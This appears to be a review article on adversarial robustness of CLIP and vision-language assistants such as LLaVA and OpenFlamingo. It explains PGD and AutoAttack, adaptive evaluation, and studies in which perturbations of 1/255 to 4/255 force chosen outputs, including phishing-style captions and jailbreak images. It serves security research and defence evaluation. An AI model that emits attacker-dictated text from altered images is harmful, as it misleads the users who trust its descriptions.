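# Zero-shot vision-language models under adaptive adversarial attack

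## How CLIP and multimodal assistants read images, and what counts as an attack

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, measures how well a caption fits an image, so it can sort images into categories it wasn't trained to recognise. Multimodal assistants such as LLaVA take an image and a question and write an answer. Both share a weakness that researchers found in image classifiers more than a decade ago. Someone who can calculate how the output depends on each pixel can change the pixels by amounts too small to notice and get a completely different output. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

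A model's accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the attack was. A model that keeps 60% accuracy may have faced an attacker who knew every detail of its defence and spent thousands of computing steps on each image, or one who didn't know about the defence and took only ten steps. The result is much stronger evidence of robustness in the first case.

### Two encoders and a similarity score

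CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is simply a long list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. The paper that introduced the model, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes how the two learned to agree, from 400 million images paired with captions. Training takes the pairs in batches. For a batch of N pairs it computes the similarity of every image to every caption, N² numbers in all, of which only N belong to true pairs. The loss for image i is

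$$-\log \frac{\exp(s\,u_i \cdot v_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s\,u_i \cdot v_j)}$$

where u and v are the image and caption vectors, scaled to length one, and s is a multiplier. The loss is small when the image's own caption scores well above the others in the batch. A mirror-image term asks the same of each caption, and training averages the two. This is contrastive training: it pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart, without any fixed list of classes.

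The missing list is what makes zero-shot classification possible. To classify a photo, the user writes one sentence per class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), runs each through the text encoder, and picks the class whose vector makes the smallest angle with the image vector. With φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and t_k for the sentence describing class k, the prediction is

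$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

CLIP turns the similarities into probabilities by multiplying each one by s, exponentiating, and dividing each result by their sum. Training adjusted s along with the model's other parameters, under a cap of 100, and 100 is the value to use in practice.

Suppose a photo of a dog has a similarity of 0.27 to the dog sentence and 0.24 to the cat sentence. These similarities correspond to angles of about 74 and 76 degrees, so the photo is only slightly closer to the dog sentence. Multiplying them by 100 gives scores of 27 and 24. Only the difference between the scores matters, and 1/(1 + e⁻³) is about 0.95, so the output is 95% dog and 5% cat. An attacker who reduces the difference in similarity by 0.03 makes the two labels equally likely, and one who reduces it by 0.06 makes the output 95% cat.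 The multiplier makes the model look more confident without widening this margin. Without it, the same similarities would give roughly 51% dog and 49% cat, and dog would still win by 0.03.

Once the user chooses the class sentences, their text vectors are fixed. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) state formally in *Robust CLIP* that the image encoder and these vectors together form an ordinary image classifier, with one score per class. Every attack developed for ordinary classifiers therefore works on CLIP without modification.

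### How an assistant inherits the encoder

LLaVA attaches a language model to CLIP's image encoder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the first version from three parts: the encoder, a single matrix W, and the language model Vicuna. The encoder produces a grid of vectors Z, one for each patch of the picture. The matrix maps each of them into the space where Vicuna keeps its word vectors:

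$$H = W \cdot Z$$

Vicuna then receives H and the words of the question as one sequence, as if the picture were a passage of text, and generates the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. LLaVA-1.5, a later version that many attack studies use, replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and takes images 336 pixels on a side, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes. Patches of 14 by 14 pixels make a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the connecting layer takes in 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers and outputs 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers. These output vectors are the only information about the picture that the language model receives.

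For security, the training recipe matters more than the sizes. Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on 595,000 captioned images, to map the encoder's vectors to meaningful positions among the word vectors. Then they trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, credits most of LLaVA's conversational skill to this second stage and little to the architecture. The encoder's weights stayed frozen throughout, so the part of LLaVA that processes pixels is identical to the public CLIP encoder. Neither stage taught the language model what to do when the encoder's output is wrong.

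Schlarmann and colleagues have direct evidence that assistants inherit the weakness when they reuse CLIP's weights. OpenFlamingo is another open assistant that uses the same CLIP encoder, but with a different language model and connecting mechanism. The team altered photos to ruin OpenFlamingo's captions, then showed the same photos to LLaVA. LLaVA's score on CIDEr, which measures how well a caption agrees with human-written ones, fell from 115.5 to 25.5. Photos altered to attack LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. Attacking each model directly lowered the scores further, to 3.1 for LLaVA and 1.1 for OpenFlamingo, so the rest of the system makes some difference, but most of the harm came through the shared encoder.

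LLaVA inherits the sensitivity of CLIP's image encoder to small changes, but an image that makes CLIP choose "cat" need not make LLaVA write about a cat. CLIP's zero-shot classification uses a single summary vector for the whole image, scaled to unit length. LLaVA uses the vectors of all the patches, taken from the encoder's second-to-last layer, and their lengths matter. An attacker can exploit the encoder's sensitivity against either system by calculating a suitable change to the image.

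### How large a change is allowed

Almost any classifier will fail if the attacker may repaint the picture, so a study has to state a limit. The usual one is the perturbation budget ε, measured in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

A digital image usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. With a budget of 1/255, an attack can raise or lower each value by up to one level, and with 4/255, by up to four. The norm does not limit how many values change, and in practice nearly all of them do. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, has 150,528 values.

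At 1/255 the altered image looks identical to the original. Schlarmann and colleagues judge changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible, but think an attentive user could notice something at 4/255. At 16/255, about 6% of the full range, a mottled grain shows on smooth areas such as sky or skin, although the subject of the photo stays clear. Budgets of 16/255 and more appear mainly in work on jailbreak images, where the attacker is often the user and doesn't need to hide the alteration. Fu (2026) notes in the survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* that 1/255 is enough to make CLIP's predictions collapse.

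Real attackers can also rotate a picture, paste a sticker on it or write words across it, and the ℓ∞ norm describes none of these changes well. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such norm-based limits are a poor match for real-world threats. They defend the limits on the grounds that a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. The ℓ∞ test is therefore good for exposing weakness, but passing it is much weaker evidence of robustness, since resistance to small pixel changes does not imply resistance to changes such as stickers.

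### Computing the perturbation

The standard method, also used against CLIP, is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established it as the benchmark attack.

1. Start from the original image plus a little random noise that stays within the budget.
2. Run the image through the model and compute the loss, which is high when the correct class gets a low probability.
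3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply.
4. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
5. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and keep all values within the valid range.
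6. Repeat from step 2.

In one line, with Π for the clipping:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

With a budget of 4/255 and a step of 1/255, a pixel value that starts at 120 can move between 116 and 124. If its gradient stays positive, the value reaches 124 within a few steps and remains there unless changes elsewhere in the image reverse the gradient's sign. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. It is faster but much weaker, because the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the loss further away.

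Discarding the size of the gradient suits the norm because the norm limits each pixel value separately, so changing the less sensitive values less would not allow the others to change more. These separate limits also explain how invisible changes can have large effects. In the example of the dog and the cat, the attacker needs to shift a difference by 0.03. If each of the 150,528 values moves by 1/255 in its most harmful direction, an average sensitivity of about 0.00005 per value (on a scale where the full pixel range is 1) is enough, as long as the effects roughly add up.

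To test whether PGD finds the worst image within the budget, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images of digits and small objects. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. This was a persuasive reason to take PGD seriously, but the evidence came from small networks and carefully run attacks, and PGD proved fallible when other people used it.

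Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures mainly to a fixed, manually chosen step size and a loss whose gradient can vanish when the model is very confident. They proposed Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε to explore widely and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations. To address the vanishing gradient, they proposed a loss based on a ratio of differences between class scores, which does not change when a model multiplies all its scores by a constant.

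AutoAttack combines four attacks that fail in different ways. Two are APGD, one with the ordinary loss and one with a version of the new loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models that were supposed to be robust. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but two models, and for 13 it was more than 10% lower. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and that modest claim has held up well.

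### What the attacker is after, and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is harder because it needs a particular one, such as "cat" for a photo of a dog. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers tend to use whichever makes their result stronger. Papers proposing an attack show targeted success, which implies untargeted success, and those proposing a defence test it against untargeted attacks, since a model that withstands those also withstands targeted ones.

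With an assistant, the target can be a whole sentence. Let y₁, …, y_L be the tokens of the sentence that the attacker has chosen, and q the user's question. The attacker looks for the image within the budget that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(y_i \mid x', q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Liu and colleagues maximised this quantity by adjusting LLaVA's weights when they trained it to give good answers. The attacker uses the same software but holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. If the chosen sentence is the beginning of a compliant reply to a harmful request, the result is one sort of jailbreak image.

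A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute all these gradients exactly. Anyone can attack CLIP, LLaVA or OpenFlamingo this way, because their weights are free to download. The weights of GPT, Claude and Gemini are private, so attackers usually try a transfer attack, in which they compute the image on open models, called surrogates, and hope it works on the closed one. The exchange of images between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo was a transfer attack in favourable conditions, because both models use the same encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that people could attack a closed product built on a public encoder without ever seeing the rest of it.

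An attacker can have full access to a model without knowing how it is defended, and much published robustness has been measured only against attackers of this kind. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025), for example, proposes a defence that adds its own perturbation to a suspicious image before CLIP classifies it. A defence-unaware attacker computes an adversarial image against plain CLIP, then submits it to the defended system. An adaptive attacker optimises the image against the whole defended system, including the added perturbation. Both can correctly be called white-box attackers of CLIP, because both have full access to its weights.

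*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that is constructed after the defence is completely specified, uses knowledge of the defence, and is limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget). If the defence then changes, the attack has to change too. The term has since been used more loosely. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, the "adaptive" attacker knows the defence's prompts and decision rules and gets up to ten rounds of queries, but has no access to weights or gradients. That is a sensible model of an attack on a commercial product, but it would be a lenient test for a defence of CLIP, because CLIP's weights are public and the defence's code usually is too.

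Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and call resistance to them an "absolute bare-minimum". They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a key. A defence may draw fresh random numbers for every image and keep them secret, but it has to work even if the attacker has read the paper describing it.

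### Why a failed attack proves so little

When an attack succeeds, it leaves behind an image within the budget that the model gets wrong. Anyone can check it, and no later finding can undo it. When an attack fails, there are two possible explanations: no such image exists, or the attack did not find it. The measured number is the same either way. If Acc_A is the accuracy that remains after attack A, all one can say about the true worst case is

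$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{worst}} \le \mathrm{Acc}_A$$

A better attack can lower the right-hand side at any time. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it is a claim about every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. They calculate that a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a system that fails one time in a billion, while an adversary deliberately searches for that failure. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on accuracy, but in 2019 their guarantees for large image classifiers covered only very small changes.

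Running an attack for too few iterations can make a model look much more robust than it is. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make the undefended LLaVA-1.5 output six chosen sentences, on 25 images each, with perturbations of 2/255. With 10,000 iterations of APGD, the attack succeeded on every image for every sentence. With 500 iterations, it succeeded only 59.3% of the time overall, and on 7 of 25 images when the target was a command to send an email. An observer who saw only the 500-iteration results might have concluded that LLaVA had some natural resistance to such commands.

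A stronger attack does not always need more computing. The same team compared two attacks on an OpenFlamingo whose encoder they had trained for robustness, again at 2/255. An earlier attack took about five hours and left the model's captions with a CIDEr score of 67.9. A new sequence of attacks, which used slower methods only on images where faster ones had failed, took 40 minutes and lowered the score to 30.4. The model and the perturbation budget were the same in both tests, so more than half of the earlier score was due to the weakness of the first attack.

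Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past every one, although nearly all had already undergone some form of adaptive evaluation. In several cases, the original testers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how the new defence differed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack can therefore reveal that a defence is broken, but surviving it is only a minimum requirement for robustness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) extends this lesson from vision models to language models, and concludes that a defence tested only against fixed attacks should not be regarded as robust.

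### Reading the scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack, and it is meaningless unless the attack and its budget are stated. It should be reported alongside clean accuracy, because a defence can increase robustness while making the model misclassify more ordinary images, which may not be worthwhile where attacks are rare. The two figures can also be measured on different samples, since attacks take a lot of computation. Schlarmann and colleagues measured clean accuracy on whole datasets and robust accuracy on 1,000 images from each.

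When a study runs several attacks, it should count an image as safe only if none of them fools the model, because a real attacker would try them all. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on half of the images, but on opposite halves. Reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the robust accuracy against both is zero.

Captions have no single right answer, so researchers score them with CIDEr. It compares the word sequences in the model's caption with those in several human captions of the same image (five, in the COCO dataset). Phrases that are rare across the dataset get more weight, so matching "a yellow train" raises the score more than matching "a picture of". Scores can exceed 100, and LLaVA scores 115.5 on clean images. A score near zero means that the caption shares almost no wording with the human captions, which can happen when the model produces nonsense,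 a fluent description of something else, or an attacker's message.

The usual measure for questions about images is VQA accuracy. Ten people answer each question in advance, and the model's answer gets full credit if at least three of them gave the same answer, and partial credit if one or two did. A perturbation can reduce this score to zero just by making the assistant reply "maybe".

Attack success rate is the hardest score to compare across studies, because each study sets its own criterion. Schlarmann and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if the chosen string appears exactly in the output, which is strict and easy to check. Studies of jailbreak images have to judge whether a reply is harmful, and their rates do not start from zero. In one test, LLaVA-1.5 complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests when the images were unaltered.

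## CLIP as an image classifier: from high accuracy to none

CLIP first became known as an unusually robust classifier. Models trained on ImageNet, the standard image classification benchmark of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, did badly on pictures of the same objects from other sources, such as sketches and paintings. Researchers call this a natural distribution shift, meaning that the test images differ in kind from the training photographs but nobody has edited them. Early reports credited CLIP with closing up to 75% of the resulting accuracy gap while matching an ordinary model on ImageNet. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, recount that claim and repeat the comparison for several of CLIP's image encoders.

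The encoders differ in design and size. ResNet-101 is a convolutional network. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that divides the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The letters B, L, H and g mark increasing model size. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | CLIP ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 62.3 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
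| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 37.7 | 68.0 | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 41.1 | 38.1 | 48.5 |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual positions) | 32.6 | 44.2 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 2.7 | 29.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 |

CLIP's ResNet-101 trails its ImageNet-trained counterpart by 14 points on ImageNet and leads it by 30 on renditions. A measure called effective robustness expresses this pattern in one number. Researchers plot many ordinary models by their accuracy on ImageNet (acc₁) and on the shifted set (acc₂), fit a trend β, and calculate how far a given model lies above it:

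$$\mathrm{acc}_2 - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1)$$

Every CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested lay above the trend on natural shifts.

The early evidence was real but less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. The first is how the images in ImageNet-A were chosen. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) reports that its makers kept only photographs that ResNet-50 models got wrong, with less than 15% confidence in the correct class. A ResNet trained on ImageNet was therefore bound to fail on it. The ImageNet-trained transformer, which has a different design, does slightly better on it than CLIP.

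CLIP may also have seen some of the test images, or close copies of them, during training. OpenAI has not released the training set, so Wang and colleagues used a public photo collection that is part of it. When they removed test images that closely resembled photos in the collection, CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2, a newer set gathered in the same way as ImageNet, and rose on a set of artificially restyled images. This suggests that overlap inflated some scores, but it is weak evidence about sketches and renditions because ImageNetV2 is the only natural shift on which CLIP had no lead over ordinary models.

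### The same encoder under a white-box attack

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the undefended CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use, on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, including cars, flowers, textures, satellite photographs and tissue samples. On unaltered images, it scored 74.9% on ImageNet and averaged 73.1% on the others. When an attack changed each pixel value by at most 2/255, both figures fell to 0.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 87.9% to 0.0%. Only ImageNet-Sketch accuracy stayed above zero, at 0.1%, and it fell to 0.0% at 4/255.

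The attacker in this test also knew the text vectors for all the classes. The team ran the first two attacks in AutoAttack, both versions of APGD, for 100 iterations each. Leaving out the other two didn't affect the result, because accuracy was already zero.

The result on tissue samples shows how much control the attacker had. That dataset has two classes, tumour and no tumour, so guessing gets about half of the answers right. CLIP scored 52.0% on the unaltered images, hardly better than guessing. Making CLIP's answers random would have left accuracy near 50%, but the attack reduced it to 0.0%, so the attacker could force a wrong answer every time.

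A much weaker attack lowers accuracy nearly as much. Xing and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD against CLIP ViT-B/32 on 16 datasets. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 2.7% at 1/255, and to 0.09% at 4/255. Accuracy at 1/255 varied by dataset. CLIP scored 14.7% on Caltech101 and 11.0% on STL-10, both collections of common objects, but 1.2% on ImageNet and 0% on aircraft models.

CLIP's remaining accuracy may reflect the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the model. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, a 2024 paper on defending CLIP, reports that undefended CLIP averaged 17.38% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255, but 1.74% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, with the same budget. The 17.38% is also more than six times what Xing and colleagues found using ten-step PGD with that budget. The term "ten-step PGD" doesn't specify the step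 size, the starting point or how the images are prepared, and any of these can change the score.

In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran PGD on the natural-shift sets, with 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Before the attack, CLIP ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 77.1% on ImageNet-R, 63.4% on ImageNetV2, 50.6% on ImageNet-A and 49.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. The attack reduced both its accuracy and that of the smaller ViT-B/32 to 0.0% on all four sets.

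Their attacker used the correct label of each image, which a real attacker might not have but hardly needs. In a further test on six other datasets, the attacker instead pushed CLIP away from its prediction for the unaltered image, and accuracy fell from 67.5% to 2.9%. Some of that 2.9% may be accidental, because pushing CLIP away from a wrong prediction can move it to the right one.

### Why average-case and worst-case robustness come apart

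Tests on sketches and renditions measure an average over images that people made or collected for other reasons. An attack looks for the worst image within a small region around each photo. With ŷ for the model's prediction, y for the correct label, and D and D′ for the original and shifted sources of images, the two quantities are

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D'}\left[\hat{y}(x) = y\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\hat{y}(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\right]$$

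A model can have high accuracy on clean images and zero accuracy under attack. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model whose score, the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, is a weighted sum of the pixel values. In this example, the image has the usual 150,528 pixel values, and every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative. Each pixel value may move up or down by 2/255.

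An attacker who knows the signs of the weights moves every value in the direction that lowers the score. The effects all add up:

$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \frac{2}{255} \approx 1.18$$

If the direction of each change is random, most of the effects cancel. The typical size of the sum then grows only with the square root of the number of values:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \frac{2}{255} \approx 0.003$$

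The largest change to any pixel is the same in both cases, but the first total is 388 times as large. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values, so it increases with resolution. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of values and doubles the ratio.

The attacker doesn't have to get every sign right, either. If the correct class leads by 0.03, random changes would have to reach ten times their typical size to overturn that lead, which practically never happens. An attacker can overturn it by getting 51.3% of the signs right, compared with the 50% expected from chance.

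Over a small enough region, a neural network such as CLIP behaves roughly like a linear model, and the gradient shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value. Experiments fit this account quite well. As a baseline for their defence, Xing and colleagues added random noise of up to 4/255 to unaltered images. Average accuracy was 61.6% with the noise and 61.5% without it. Changes of up to 1/255 chosen by PGD had reduced accuracy to 2.7%.

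The approximation is not perfect, however. In tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the single-step fast gradient sign method left CLIP ViT-B/16 with 11.8% accuracy at 4/255, and APGD left it with 0.1%. The gradient signs at the starting point are enough to fool CLIP on most images, and following the curvature of the loss fools it on nearly all the rest.

A sketch differs from a photograph by far more than 4/255 at most pixels, but the artist didn't use CLIP's weights to draw it, so there's no reason for the changes to combine to lower the correct class's score. CLIP's training data also came from the web, which has many captioned drawings and paintings. That data could not have included perturbations computed from CLIP's trained weights, which did not exist yet.

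### CLIP compared with ordinary classifiers

CLIP's vulnerability could be common to all undefended image classifiers. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran CLIP and ImageNet-trained models on the same benchmark, which has 7 natural shifts, 3 synthetic shifts and 11 attacks. The synthetic shifts alter existing images without reference to any model, for example by adding blur, fog or compression, or by replacing an object's texture. Ten of the attacks change pixels within a set limit, and the eleventh writes the name of a wrong class on the image.

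On synthetic shifts such as blur and noise, CLIP was less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. Much of this gap comes from its lower accuracy on ImageNet itself, and its effective robustness was comparable to theirs. CLIP's advantage on sketches did not extend to these synthetic shifts.

CLIP was more fragile under attack. The results below are percentages for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The pixel attacks used 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

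| Condition | Trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| White-box, many steps (BIM, which is PGD without the random start) | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| White-box, one step (fast gradient sign method) | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| Outputs only (NES, which estimates the gradient from repeated queries) | 75.5 | 42.8 |
| Transfer from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 (MIM, which adds momentum to BIM) | 79.3 | 62.6 |
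| Name of a wrong class written on the image | 80.1 | 45.6 |

CLIP's loss of accuracy depended heavily on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with its weights reduced its accuracy to zero, one who could only query it reduced accuracy by about 24 points, and one who computed the image on an unrelated network reduced it by about 4 points. The last result doesn't show that CLIP resists transfer attacks in general, because the unrelated network was a ResNet trained on ImageNet, which is a poor substitute for CLIP.

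Both models fail completely or almost completely under the many-step attack, so accuracy under that attack cannot be used to tell which is weaker. Wang and colleagues also searched for the smallest change that fools each model on each image. With BIM, the median for CLIP ViT-B/16 was 0.001 of the full pixel range, or about a quarter of a step on the 255-step scale from black to white. For the ImageNet-trained version, it was 0.004, or one full step. An ordinary image file can store only whole steps, so an attacker who saves the picture has to use a larger change than is typically needed to fool CLIP.

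Wang and colleagues attribute CLIP's failure to the absence of adversarial examples from its training. That explains why CLIP is vulnerable, but not why it is more vulnerable than the ordinary models, which also trained without such examples. CLIP may be more vulnerable because it compares an image with sentences whose vectors lie close together, which leaves only a narrow margin between classes, but the study did not test this. To see whether better sentences would help, the researchers searched automatically for prompts that improve classification, but accuracy under the many-step white-box attacks remained at zero.

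The written words exploit a weakness that is more specific to CLIP. Captions often repeat text that appears in the picture, so CLIP learned to associate an object with its written name as well as its appearance. An attacker can therefore change CLIP's answer by writing "guillotine" several times on a photo of a kite, without using gradients or hiding the text. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this attack reduced CLIP ViT-B/16 to 9.5% accuracy, while the ImageNet-trained version kept 67.4%.

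### Larger encoders and more data

Scale improved CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether it also helps against attacks. The paper compares OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 from OpenCLIP, an open project that reproduces CLIP with larger models and public data. The attack was again the first two parts of AutoAttack at 2/255.

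| Undefended encoder | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, 2/255 | 13 other datasets, unaltered | 13 other datasets, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.4 | 0.0 | 71.6 | 0.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 77.2 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 76.9 | 0.0 |

Under attack, the highest accuracy any of the three encoders kept on any dataset was 0.3%, by ViT-H/14 on CIFAR-10. Versions of the same encoders fine-tuned on attacked images kept more than 40% on ImageNet, so the architecture is not what caused the failure.

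Larger CLIP models may be slightly harder to fool, even though their accuracy under attack is also zero. Wang and colleagues measured the smallest change needed to fool each model with DeepFool, an attack designed to find minimal changes. The median was 0.0002 of the pixel range for CLIP's ResNet-50 and 0.0005 for a much larger version of the same network. That is more than double, but still only about an eighth of one pixel step. Similar gains would have to continue through many more increases in size before they hindered an attacker with a budget of 2/255.

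Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) reported results that at first seem more encouraging in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. These included EVA02-CLIP, a newer CLIP variant, and SigLIP 2, Google's successor to SigLIP, which replaced CLIP's contrastive loss with a separate yes-or-no judgement for each pairing of image and caption. The team measured how often a model misclassified altered versions of images it had originally classified correctly. This rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size and by 3.2 for every tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tend to be trained on more data, and when the team separated the two effects, size accounted for 12.5 points and data for only 0.5. The large version of SigLIP 2 was among the best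 models.

The alterations, however, were colour changes, geometric masks, added objects, corruptions and artistic renditions. The attacker never used a model's gradients, and Zimmerli and colleagues list gradient-based attacks as future work. Despite the word "adversarial" in its title, the study shows that scale improves average-case robustness, where CLIP was already strong. Jia and colleagues' finding that SigLIP 2 did best overall among 22 models on misleading text, ImageNet-A and generated images of animals in odd scenes also concerns average-case robustness.

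There is less evidence on newer encoders under gradient attack. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) compared six encoders on its own measure rather than classification accuracy. Adversarially trained encoders scored far above undefended CLIP, while the original SigLIP scored about the same as CLIP at every attack budget. SigLIP differs from CLIP in loss, scale and training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these. *Robust-LLaVA*, a 2025 study of encoders inside LLaVA, found that a ViT-L/14 trained on a larger set of ordinary images did better on unaltered images than a smaller, adversarially trained encoder, but had minimal resistance to white-box attack.

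None of these studies measured the accuracy of SigLIP 2 or EVA-CLIP under a white-box attack. Both are probably vulnerable, because their ordinary training does not reward stability against adversarial perturbations, but this is still an inference from related models.

Improving one kind of robustness can also reduce the other. Jia and colleagues found that versions of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images did worse than standard CLIP on ImageNet-A. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports a loss of 45 to 50 percentage points for two such models, but also that training on attacked images from the start can preserve ordinary accuracy.

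## LLaVA and OpenFlamingo: images that dictate what the assistant says

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo process images with the same CLIP encoder that scored 0.0% on attacked ImageNet photos. An attack on a classifier can only change the label it outputs, but these assistants write free text, so an attacker can try to choose the exact sentence the user reads.

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, tried this on OpenFlamingo. They considered a third party who posts a slightly altered photo on the web. When an honest user asks an assistant to describe it, the assistant replies with a link to a phishing site or a false news item. The user has little reason to be suspicious, because the photo looks normal and the assistant is usually right. The change has to be hard to notice, so they used perturbation budgets of 1/255 and 4/255.

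Researchers had steered older captioning networks by 2018, and other groups attacked multimodal models in the same months of 2023 as Schlarmann and Hein. Those groups used budgets of 16/255 or more, or set no limit. Schlarmann and Hein appear to have been the first to make a modern multimodal model write an exact sentence with changes as small as 1/255.

### Wrong captions and chosen captions

A targeted attack raises the probability that the model gives to the attacker's sentence. An untargeted attack uses the same formula in reverse to lower the probability of a correct human caption. Targeted attacks are much harder because the model must produce every token of one specific sentence, while an untargeted attack can succeed with any of countless wrong captions. Schlarmann and Hein measured the difference on 100 photos at 1/255, using APGD.

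| Iterations | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Targeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0 |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12 |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83 |

An attack of ten steps, a common setting in tests of CLIP, more than halves the caption score, which is normally about 84. But targeted attacks tested with only ten steps would appear not to work at all.

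The pair could run only 500 iterations in their larger tests. At 1/255, the attack produced "Please reset your password" on 51.7% of photos, but a longer sentence about side effects of vaccination on only 4.0%. At 4/255, the rates were 100% and 83.8%. OpenFlamingo also accepts captioned example images before the real one. Altering four of these examples as well raised the password rate at 1/255 from 53.2% to 86.0%, though few attackers would have that much control over someone else's prompt.

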